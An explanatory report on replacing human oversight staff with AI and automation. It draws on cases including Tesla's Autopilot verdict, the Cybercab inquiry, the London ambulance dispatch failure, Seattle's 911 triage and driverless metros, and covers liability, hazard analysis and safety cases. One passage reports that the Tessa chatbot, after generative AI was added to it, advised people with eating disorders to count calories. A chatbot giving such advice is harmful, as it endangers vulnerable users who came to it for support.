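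A jury considered a related question in a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and looked for it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside, killing her and seriously injuring him. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake.

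In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. It said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

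The verdict does not establish that the name Autopilot caused the crash, because the plaintiffs also criticised the design, including Tesla's decision to let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not intended for. Dividing responsibility, as the jury did, is a reasonable way to treat such cases, since a driver can be at fault for carelessness that the company made more likely.

### The Cybercab's certificate

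Tesla's newer robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified the car, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* that a vehicle in Europe needs approval before it can carry passengers. Stan (2026) stresses in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Tesla did not invent self-certification as a shortcut. The dispute is over whether a company can certify a vehicle that lacks controls the standards require.

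Tesla argues that the Cybercab already complies and needs no exemption. Exempted vehicles are limited to 2,500 a year, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), while Tesla wants to build millions. Its competitor Zoox made a similar argument in 2022. After disputing the matter with NHTSA for about two years, Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, which it received in summer 2026.

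NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) contains 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. NHTSA asked which standards Tesla thought did not apply to a car without a driver, and whether Tesla had temporarily fitted human controls to the Cybercab to certify it. It also demanded any evidence that the car does not comply, even from tests that Tesla considered invalid. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) reports that NHTSA quoted a rule that brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control" and asked how a car without a pedal meets it.

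Tesla had until 30 September to reply to NHTSA, which extended the deadline to 30 October after the company asked for eight more weeks. The public version of Tesla's response, described in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Passengers and independent engineers therefore cannot read the answers Tesla gave NHTSA.

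Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors that the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about its plans for years. NHTSA is rewriting several of the standards, including the one on brake pedals, so the legal conflict may disappear. But the agency says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes.

The inquiry concerns the car's equipment. Even a valid certificate would provide little information about how well the software drives, so a passenger or a city should not treat it as evidence that the car is safe without a driver.

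### Why buyers often do not or cannot check

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that people too readily assume an AI product works. Public debate then skips to whether the product is fair or whether people consented to its use. But a product that does not work can cause harm even if its purpose is unobjectionable, and critics who warn about its power may unintentionally advertise it.

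The researchers classify how products fail. Some attempt an impossible task, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others contain engineering mistakes, break down in conditions their designers did not anticipate, or cannot do what the vendor claimed. The researchers recommend asking for evidence that a product works before debating how to use it, and enforcing existing consumer protection and product liability law. The case against Evolv is an example of enforcing consumer protection law.

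The argument is strongest where the task itself is doubtful or nobody outside the company has measured performance. It applies less well to Epic's revised model, which works to some extent, but better in some hospitals than in others. A buyer of that model needs to know how well it works for particular patients and staffing levels.

Trade secrecy is one obstacle to checking vendors' claims. Outsiders cannot freely inspect a proprietary model, though Epic says that its customers have "complete transparency". Robotaxi companies keep their rates of remote intervention secret. According to Electrek, Tesla redacted the descriptions in all its reports of crashes involving its automated driving system until it released 17 of them. The system turned out not to be at fault in most of those crashes, so secrecy can also hide evidence that favours a company.

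Contracts can also make it harder for buyers to learn about problems or act on them. Some licences for conventional database software forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's permission. Under a long contract, a buyer that discovers a problem after signing may have to keep paying for the product, which is why the right to cancel was valuable to Evolv's customers.

Many buyers never run a local trial. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. A trial takes time and expertise. Suppose a hospital admits 5,000 patients a year and 2% develop sepsis. In a month it will see about eight cases, too few to tell a good model from a poor one. In a year it will see about 100. If the model catches 60 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. Hospitals can get an answer sooner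 by testing the model on past records or by pooling their results.

The safest trial is a silent one, in which the software calculates its scores but staff do not see them. This prevents the alerts from influencing the diagnoses used to judge them. A silent trial is hard to arrange once a hospital relies on the system. The four health systems that switched to Epic's revised model could not test both versions silently, because they needed the alerts for patient care.

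### Limits that buyers overlook

Vendors often state the limits of their products. Epic told hospitals to choose thresholds suited to their staff and warned that scores in the first hour are unreliable without a blood count. Tesla told drivers to stay attentive. A hospital that installs a model without tuning it, or a driver who reaches for a phone, bears some responsibility for what follows.

A vendor's responsibility depends partly on whether the buyer could realistically stay within the product's stated limits. A hospital can change a threshold before it uses the software, but a driver cannot stay perfectly attentive for months behind a system that almost never needs help. The vendor can predict this from decades of research on monitoring. A warning is also less effective if the product's name suggests the opposite.

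Buyers can make vendors' claims more useful by always asking for the sensitivity and the number of false alarms at the same threshold, measured on patients or conditions like their own, with a written definition of an error. A contract can then require the vendor to meet those figures in a local trial. This would also reward vendors who make accurate claims, since their modest figures otherwise look worse than a competitor's exaggerated ones.

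### Did the claims lead to staff cuts?

Little public evidence directly shows managers citing a product's performance as their reason for reducing oversight. Boeing's promise that pilots could switch to the 737 MAX without simulator training is a clear case, though it concerned training, not the number of pilots. Uber also explained why it dropped its second operator, but its explanation concerned its own tablet, not a vendor's product. The Cybercab also reduces oversight, since nobody on board can steer it, but Tesla both makes and operates the cars.

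The link is weaker in the other cases. The FTC's allegation about labour costs concerns what Evolv promised, not whether any school dismissed guards because of that promise. There appears to be no public evidence that hospitals cut nurses because of Epic's model or doctors because of Pieces' summaries. Judging from research on automation bias, hospital staff are more likely to look less carefully than to lose their jobs.

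Engineers who analyse hazards may face a similar pressure. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that some vendors and consultants claim AI can reduce the effort of safety certification by 60% to 80%. Siddique expects managers who see a tool draft an analysis in minutes to give engineers less time to look for what it missed. The paper presents a mathematical theory and does not document a company where this has happened.

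A simple version of the theory shows how the benefit could disappear. Suppose an engineer finds 80% of a system's hazards and an AI tool, working independently, finds 50%. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and find 90%. If managers then cut the engineer's time so much that the engineer finds only 56%, the two together find 78%, slightly less than the 80% the engineer used to find alone. Siddique expects the real result to be worse if engineers read the tool's analysis first, because they will spend most of their time checking the hazards it lists and less time looking for others. If engineers did their own analysis before seeing the tool's, they would avoid much of this problem but give up most of the savings that the vendors advertise.

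## What organisations knew before they cut staff

A staff cut is certain to save money, starting with the next payroll, while the harm is rare, may come years later, and often falls on passengers or patients who had no part in the decision. An organisation can therefore know about a danger and cut staff anyway. Sometimes that is a reasonable choice, so evidence that somebody gave a warning doesn't by itself show that the decision was wrong. We also need to know how much acting on the warning would have cost and how many similar warnings were not followed by harm.

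### When a precaution is worth its cost

American courts often use a formula from a 1947 case, United States v. Carroll Towing, which happened to concern a missing operator. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore, where he had been for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). Under the Hand formula, an organisation is negligent if it omits a precaution for which:

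B < P × L

Hand decided that the barge's owner should have kept an attendant on board during working hours.

Suppose a night team costs £500,000 a year and a serious accident would cause £20 million of harm. The chance of an accident is 5% a year without the team and 1% with it. P is the difference, 4 percentage points, because the team does not remove all the risk. P × L is £800,000, which is more than the team costs, so the organisation should keep it. If the team only lowers the risk from 1% to 0.2%, P × L is £160,000 and the organisation can reasonably do without it.

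A few years of experience will not be enough to tell which of these cases is true, because the chance of three years with no accident without the team is 86% in the first and 97% in the second.

The organisation also has a financial incentive to make the wrong decision. If it would bear only a tenth of the £20 million, through compensation and lost business, then even in the first case the team saves it just £80,000 a year. A manager who cuts the team and leaves after three years will probably have saved £1.5 million and seen no accident.

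Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the formula to AI and finds B, the burden of taking a precaution, hard to define. If a hospital buys software because it detects patterns in scans that doctors cannot see, doctors cannot verify those patterns however hard they try, so B is in effect infinite for that precaution. The hospital could instead run a silent trial or have a doctor read the scans separately, both at a finite cost.

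### How a danger comes to look normal

People tend to lower their estimates of the probability of an accident while nothing goes wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People accept a departure from the design or the rules, see no bad result, and come to regard the departure as normal.

Vaughan was studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unsafe at any AUC* that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures below those the rockets were designed for. Pressure at both NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch.

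Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. By the zero-failure bound, the 24 earlier flights without a disaster were consistent with a risk of up to 12% per flight. They were even weaker evidence that a launch colder than any before it would be safe.

A staff cut can follow the same course. The first hundred shifts with one person fewer usually go well. Uber had run its test cars with one operator instead of two for about five months, without a death, when a manager warned executives about the cars.

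### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

The managers of London's ambulance dispatch system, which used conventional software, had plenty of warning. The main account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

Under the old system, control assistants wrote each emergency call on a form, and a conveyor belt took it to colleagues who identified duplicates and chose an ambulance. Managers wanted a computer to propose the ambulance for most calls, leaving human allocators only the most complex ones. The plan reduced the allocators' authority more than it cut headcount. No other British emergency service had gone so far, and London's managers intended to make the change in a single step.

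| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1990 | Consultants advise allowing 19 months and £1.5 million for a ready-made system, and much more for a purpose-built one | Managers order a purpose-built system for January 1992, on a budget of about £1.5 million |
| Early 1991 | Most prospective suppliers question the timetable | Managers call it non-negotiable |
| Early 1991 | Some bidders doubt that the communications system can carry the load | No sign that anyone acted |
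| May 1991 | A fire service reports that the chosen software firm is overstretched | The board does not hear of it and approves the contract four days later |
| June 1991 | A project meeting notes that such work usually takes 18 months, not six | No sign that anyone followed it up |

The winning bid was about £700,000 lower than the next and included only £35,000 for the dispatch software. The firm had previously supplied emergency services only with administrative systems. The inquiry thought no software company could have delivered a workable system under those constraints.

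On 26 October 1992 the service began relying solely on the computer's choices, and staff had no paper backup. Managers also rearranged the control room, so staff sat in unfamiliar places, away from colleagues they had solved problems with before.

The software needed almost perfect information about each ambulance's location and status. When the information was wrong, the software produced more error messages for staff to deal with, and ambulances were delayed. Callers then rang again, and the system did not always recognise the duplicates. If 30% of calls lead to another call, 1,000 emergencies produce about 1,430 calls. If delays push the share to 60%, the same 1,000 emergencies produce 2,500 calls.

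Some calls disappeared, several ambulances went to the same incident and others took hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*. The health secretary blamed "exceptional circumstances" (Hansard, 1992), but the inquiry found that the days had not been exceptionally busy and that most of the extra calls were duplicates or people ringing back. On 4 November a minor programming error crashed the system. Nobody had adequately tested the switch to the backup, which failed too, and staff went back to pen and paper. When the inquiry reported, no coroner had found that a late ambulance had caused a death.

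The warnings were more mixed than the table suggests. Several bidders said they could meet the deadline, though some expected difficulty. The managers had inherited a service with very poor response times, so delay also carried risks. The inquiry wrote that some bidders' questions "with hindsight, had more significance than perhaps was obvious at the time". But the service could have tested the backup and kept the paper forms for a few months at little cost. Don Page, who led the inquiry, also criticised managers for not listening to staff, according to Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993). The inquiry still recommended computer dispatch, introduced in stages.

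### The eating-disorders helpline and Tessa

In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, told its helpline staff that it would close the service from 1 June. A few employees and about 200 volunteers ran the helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had contacted in the previous year. The charity would continue to offer a chatbot called Tessa.

The helpline staff had just formed a union and called the closure retaliation. NEDA cited long waits and the legal risk of having volunteers handle increasingly severe cases, and said its chatbot, Tessa, was not a replacement. But people who had relied on the helpline lost the human service and still had the chatbot for the time being.

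Tessa had done reasonably well in a trial. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use it or to wait. Those who used it became somewhat less worried about their weight and shape. But the trial tested prevention, not the care of people who were already ill. At the time, Tessa also gave only answers that people had written in advance.

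Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, later added generative AI to it. NEDA said it had not agreed to this, while Cass said its contract allowed the change. In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, published replies in which Tessa recommended counting calories and losing one to two pounds a week. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, two days before the helpline closed.

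Helpline workers had argued publicly that a chatbot could not do their job. A more specific warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorders charity reported Tessa for urging a user to choose healthy snacks over crisps (Wells, 2023, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health*, NPR). Cass removed the text, but the report should have prompted a wider check before the helpline closed. Nobody has shown how many users received such advice or came to harm.

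### Seattle's 911 calls

In 2019 a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the Fire Department in a memo that using AI to analyse 911 medical calls could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). The officer recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that these recommendations apparently led to almost no action.

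In December 2023 the department began using software from Corti, a Danish company, during live calls. The software listens to every medical call and prompts dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*). It did not replace the call-takers, who make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt.

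Diversions to the nurse line rose by 32%, but the department's medical director had first put the increase at 50%. The 32% rise doesn't show how often dispatchers follow the AI's advice, though The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026) takes it to suggest that they do so more often than not. If there used to be 1,000 diversions, the extra 320 could come from 400 prompts or from 4,000. Dispatchers also didn't start using the nurse line at more similar rates, which the medical director had hoped the prompts would achieve. If they had been following the prompts automatically, their rates would probably have converged.

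The department has no figures on whether callers are better or worse off. When Beekman wrote, the city was not tracking how long people sent to the nurse line waited for an ambulance. In 2022, before the AI prompts began, Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours and was later found dead at home. By September 2026 officials were considering tracking the waits, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026).

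Nobody has published a check that would show whether the 2019 warning was right. The department could run the software on recorded calls and compare its mistakes for callers with different accents. Other emergency services face similar choices. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The emergency professionals surveyed favoured starting with routine tasks and broadly agreed that AI would never replace human staff.

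### San Francisco's objections in 2023

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. City transport officials had objected in writing for months. They reported cars stopping in traffic and blocking buses and emergency crews, and asked for a gradual expansion with better data. The fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year, and its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said the cars were "not ready for prime time".

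The companies cited the danger of human drivers, and some disabled residents spoke in favour of the service. John Reynolds, a commissioner and former Cruise lawyer, accepted that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers but thought the cars could make roads safer.

The next evening, about ten Cruise cars stopped and blocked traffic in the North Beach district. Cruise blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival. The officials had clearly foreseen this kind of failure, and gradual expansion would have limited its scale. But they had not warned that a car might drag a pedestrian, as one did that October, so their warning about stopped cars should not count as a prediction of everything that later went wrong with robotaxis.

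### Known risks and normal accidents

Kroll and colleagues consider ignored warnings typical of disasters. They review cases such as Chernobyl and Challenger and conclude that the dangers were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon" for social, political and economic reasons. The causes they list include constant rush and a culture in which staff hide bad news. In London, the work was constantly rushed, and staff may also have hidden bad news, since the adverse reference never reached the board.

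The sociologist Charles Perrow argued instead, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that small faults in a sufficiently complex system can combine in ways that nobody anticipates and that operators cannot understand at the time. If the system is also tightly coupled, so that each step quickly triggers the next, the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called such accidents normal because some will happen eventually, however careful people are.

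The disagreement affects what an organisation should do. If people know about the danger, the organisation should give those who raise it enough power to delay a launch. If nobody can know about it, listening to warnings won't help much, and the organisation needs a simpler system with more slack. Staff often provide that slack. In London, an allocator could leave a paper form on a desk while working out what was wrong with it. Removing people can therefore make a system more tightly coupled, even if the machine replacing them is reliable.

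The two accounts are partly compatible. Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow and accept that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. They also write that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system, which fits awkwardly with their claim that the dangers were well known.

The foreseeability test concerns only the kind of failure, so its result depends heavily on how broadly we define the kind. A warning that "the software may fail" is true of every system, so it cannot make a failure foreseeable in any useful sense. If a warning had to give the date and the exact sequence of events, no failure would be foreseeable. A workable rule is to count a warning only if it points to a precaution. For example, doubts about whether London's communications system could carry the load count because they pointed to a load test.

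### What hindsight does to judgement

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of how likely it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, he had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four possible endings. Those who did not learn the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. People who were told a different ending also tended to rate that ending as more likely. The effect remained when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending.

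In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects people's judgment of a staffing decision. They asked some people whether a city should pay a drawbridge operator to watch for floods over the winter, and 24% said yes. Others learned that the city had not done so and that a flood had followed. Of these, 57% found the city negligent.

The first two criteria for foreseeability, a dated memo and an earlier accident, are fairly robust because hindsight cannot create either one. Hindsight can still affect which memos investigators look for and how much importance they give them. The hazard analysis criterion is much more vulnerable to hindsight. A good test would be to give the system's design to engineers who have not heard of the accident and see whether they list the hazard.

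Htin expects hindsight to be particularly harmful in AI cases. If nobody can explain why a model failed, a court has little to judge by except the bad result. Htin suggests a central database of failures, so that courts could check what developers had reason to know at the time.

### Warnings that never come true

The London, Tessa and Challenger cases are well known because they ended badly. We rarely hear about the memos worried engineers wrote before successful launches, and without them we cannot tell how well a warning predicts failure.

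Suppose 1,000 organisations automate a job and 50 have a serious failure. Somebody gave a warning in 40 of the 50 failures, but also in 380 of the 950 successes. An investigator who studies only the failures will find that 80% had a warning, but only about 10% of the organisations with a warning failed (40 of 420). If 80% of the successes had also been preceded by a warning, organisations with a warning would have been no more likely to fail than those without one.

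Acting on warnings can make sense even when most of them are wrong. In the example, organisations with a warning fail more than five times as often as those without one. If a failure costs £20 million, a precaution that halves the 10% risk is worth up to about £1 million.

In aviation, one warning about cutting crew did not come true. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. When manufacturers automated much of the engineer's work, pilots' unions warned that a crew of two would be less safe. An American presidential task force rejected the argument in 1981. Two-pilot jets became standard, and the rate of fatal accidents fell greatly over the following decades. Many other improvements contributed to that fall, so it does not prove that removing the engineer did no harm, but it hardly supports the unions' warning.

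### Driverless metros

Driverless urban trains have carried passengers in Kobe since 1981 and in Lille since 1983, and now run in dozens of cities. Serious accidents have been rare. In 1993 a train in Osaka failed to stop at the end of the line, injuring more than 200 people. In 2019 a broken wire kept a command from reaching the motors of a train in Yokohama, and the train set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring 14.

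In the worst recent collision, in Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a driver was manually operating an empty train when it hit an automatic train carrying passengers, injuring more than 200 people. The accident supports the argument for automation in routine service, but it also shows that operators need practice for the unusual moments when they take control.

The safety record of driverless metros is hard to compare with that of lines with drivers. There appears to be no public dataset comparing injury rates on otherwise similar lines, and many driverless lines are newer and have platform-edge doors, which prevent falls whether or not the train has a driver. The record is good evidence that an organisation can safely remove drivers after removing many of the hazards they watched for, but much weaker evidence that it can do so on city streets.

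### Waymo's injury record

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. TNW reported 170 million miles that June, presumably from an older count.

Waymo did the analysis itself, using a method it has published. It counts its own crashes from reports it must file with federal regulators. It estimates the human rate from police records and mileage in the same areas, adjusting for where its cars drive. The difference is too large to be chance. If human drivers have, for illustration, four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars about 194. Random variation in a count of 194 would change the 82% reduction by only about three percentage points either way.

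The human benchmark is less certain. In earlier analyses, Waymo raised it to account for a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If the latest analysis did the same, removing the adjustment would lower the reduction from 82% to about 74%, which is still very large. Outsiders can check much of the crash data, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage.

The analysis provides little evidence about deaths, because human drivers would average only about three over that distance. It also does not rule out a serious weakness in one condition, such as closed freeway lanes. The record reflects the performance of the cars and remote staff together, so it does not show that Waymo could manage with fewer remote staff.

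Preventing hundreds of injury crashes is still a substantial benefit, and a regulator that had kept the cars off the road until every warning was resolved might have caused more harm than it prevented. But the Hand formula applies to each precaution separately, so a company whose cars prevent many injuries may still be negligent if it omits a cheap safeguard that would have prevented a few more.

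### Applying the test

The table applies the three criteria for foreseeability to the main cases. "None known" means that no public source describes one, though a company may have unpublished memos.

| Case | Written warning | Similar earlier event | Hazard analysis would have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| London ambulances, 1992 | Yes | Partly: an earlier system failed its load tests | Yes |
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Yes | Yes: operators had used phones | Yes |
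| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Yes: a test pilot's finding in 2012 | Only before the second crash | Yes |
| Tessa, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British flight plans, 2023 | Partly: the specification covered duplicate names | None known | Probably |
| Cruise dragging, 2023 | None known | None known | Yes |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Austin school bus, 2026 | Partly: a recall for a related fault | Partly: cars had passed buses for other reasons | Yes |
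| Wuhan stoppage, 2026 | None known | Yes | Probably: the cause is undisclosed |
| Waymo in closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the ten cases clearly meet at least one of the first two criteria, so we can call them foreseeable without guessing what an analyst would have found. This proportion cannot be generalised to all failures, because these cases are unusually well documented. The Boeing case shows that foreseeing a risk may not be enough to stop it, since the FAA let the planes keep flying despite its own estimate of further crashes.

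The last column has a "yes" or "probably" in every row, as we might expect when people fill it in after the accident. The case against Cruise depends entirely on that column and the British case largely does, so these two are the best candidates for Perrow's kind of accident. The case against Cruise is stronger, because the danger of moving a car after a collision is much easier to imagine than the rare combination of waypoints that caused the British failure.

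## Tests and rules that make staff cuts conditional

A hazard analysis before a staff cut takes a few weeks of engineers' time and can set conditions for the cut: how many people need to stay, what they need to be able to do, and which results should lead the employer to bring the others back.

### A worked hazard analysis

One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts use it to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous to give, or to withhold, in some situation. They can therefore find ways an accident could happen even when every part works as intended, whereas many older methods concentrate on which parts could break.

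Suppose an ambulance service plans to let software choose which ambulance goes to each call, and to cut its dispatchers from six to one. The analysts start with the loss they want to prevent (a patient dies waiting) and the hazard that leads to it (an urgent call has no ambulance on the way). They then draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what information comes back. Here, the software sends crews to calls, the crews press buttons to report when they are free, and the one remaining dispatcher watches a screen.

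Next, the analysts ask four questions about each command. The table shows this step for the command "send an ambulance" when a heatwave causes a surge in demand.

| How could the command be unsafe? | Example during the surge |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The software sends nobody because its records show no free ambulance |
| It is wrong for the situation | The software sends a second ambulance to a duplicate call |
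| It comes too late or in the wrong order | A cardiac arrest waits behind earlier, minor calls |
| It stops too soon | The software closes a call before any crew has accepted it |

Finally, the analysts look for causes and find that busy crews forget to press their buttons, so the software treats free ambulances as occupied. A dispatcher would have radioed those crews, but one person can't do that for the whole city.

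The analysis leads to a requirement that if an urgent call has had no ambulance assigned for 60 seconds, the software must pass it to a dispatcher who can radio the crews and overrule the software. This requirement also determines how many dispatchers the service needs. Suppose the service gets 60 urgent calls in an ordinary hour and the software passes on 2% of them. If each takes five minutes, that is six minutes of work. In an hour of the surge, the service gets 180 urgent calls and the software passes on 20%, which is 36 calls and three hours of work. Three dispatchers would have no time to spare, so the service needs at least four, although even a single dispatcher would be idle for most of an ordinary hour.

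The 2% and 20% figures have to come from trials, since STPA does not supply them. Analysts can also leave something out of the control structure. But they only need to ask what happens when calls arrive faster than usual, without having to predict the heatwave.

### What a safety case must contain

A safety case connects claims to evidence. The ambulance service might claim that no urgent call will wait unnoticed. It would argue that the software passes on every stuck call and that enough dispatchers will be there to take them, and support this with test results and staff rotas. A reader can then see what evidence is missing.

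Two standards set out what such a case should cover for automated vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 whose drafting Koopman led, lists hazards and design questions that the developer must address or explain leaving out. It calls for an independent assessment but sets no pass mark. It also calls for measurements after launch that would reveal a false assumption. For example, if the case assumes that remote staff answer within ten seconds, the company has to keep checking that they do.

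ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Developers who follow it find the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, make the system safe in them, and search for unsafe conditions nobody has identified yet. Cruise's dragging accident is a good example of such a hazard, since investigators found no fault that could have contributed to it.

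California now requires a safety case for driverless cars. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk of causing an injury or "exacerbating injury". Among other things, the company has to describe how its cars behave after a crash, its average and maximum network delays, and how it tests its incident response plans. It may include the expected fleet size but is not required to, which is unfortunate because fleet size largely determined how badly the San Francisco blackout went.

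The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, which is the main weakness of this method. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was "safe anyway". A reviewer should therefore have the time to examine the case and the authority to reject it.

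### Withdrawing people in stages

A careful organisation would first run the software alongside its full staff. The dispatchers choose ambulances as usual, without seeing the software's choices, and a panel later reviews the calls where the two differed. Suppose they differ on 600 of 10,000 calls, and the panel finds the dispatcher was clearly right in 200. If 120 of those 200 happened while crews were too busy to update their status, the service has learned that it still needs dispatchers at those times.

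The service then lets the software make the choices while the dispatchers watch, and records each intervention with its reason. The number of interventions may fall because the software has improved or because the dispatchers have stopped checking, so the service should also plant some errors and count how many the dispatchers catch.

Before any staff leave, the service rehearses a surge in calls and a software outage with the number of staff it intends to keep. It might replay its busiest day at double speed, then switch off the software without warning and time how long staff take to return to manual dispatch. London's ambulance service had not adequately tested its backup in 1992, and a rehearsal like this would probably have exposed the problem.

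The service can then remove people from one condition at a time, starting where the evidence is best. Routine transfers between hospitals might come first and major incidents last, if at all. This makes the work harder for the people who remain. At a workshop recorded in National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls. The staff became more stressed because they no longer had easy calls between the hard ones. Software that handles 70% of the calls may therefore do much less than 70% of the work.

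At the same workshop, the engineer Missy Cummings warned against assuming that a system built for one setting will work in another. She cited Cruise, which expanded in San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses. A system therefore needs a separate trial for each new condition.

The service can reverse the cut only if it keeps people who can do the job. If a new dispatcher needs six months of training, dismissing the old ones commits the service to the software for at least that long. The service could instead move them to other duties for the first year and have them work regular shifts of manual dispatch.

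The service should also decide beforehand which results would reverse the cut, because managers get used to bad results that arrive gradually. Suppose it expects two serious delays a month and decides to bring people back after any month with six or more. If delays are independent and the true rate is two, six or more will occur by chance in 1.7% of months, or about once in five years. If the rate rises to six, the rule has a 55% chance of detecting the change in the first month and an 80% chance within two. A threshold of four would detect it sooner but cause a false alarm about every seven months.

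### Terms for the purchase contract

A buyer can write several of these conditions into its contract. It can keep its staff and hold back part of the payment until the software has met the vendor's stated figures in a local trial.

The buyer also needs access to failure data, including its own logs and prompt notice of relevant faults that other customers find. The supplier should also tell the buyer about significant changes, and the buyer should have the right to repeat the trial before accepting them. NATS did not know that a 2021 rewrite had removed a safeguard from its flight-plan software, and the eating-disorders charity NEDA said it had not agreed to generative AI in its chatbot.

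Liability for stated performance is harder to negotiate. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at roughly a year's fees. Suppose a hospital pays £300,000 a year for software and saves £1 million a year by cutting its night staff. If the software performs worse than the vendor stated and temporary staff cost £1.5 million a year, the hospital would still have to pay at least £1.2 million of that cost. A better contract would require the vendor to pay for temporary staff until performance reaches the stated figure. A vendor that believes its own figures should not charge much for this promise. A small hospital may have too little bargaining power to get this term alone, but several could buy together.

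### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

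Neither article applies to these systems yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

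The Act's high-risk list includes software that prioritises emergency calls or dispatches ambulances, so it would cover a system like Seattle's. But Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains, which come mainly under their own safety laws. Most conventional software, such as Britain's flight-plan system, does not count as AI under the Act.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the company refuses or if the case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove. A maker remains responsible for defects in updates it controls.

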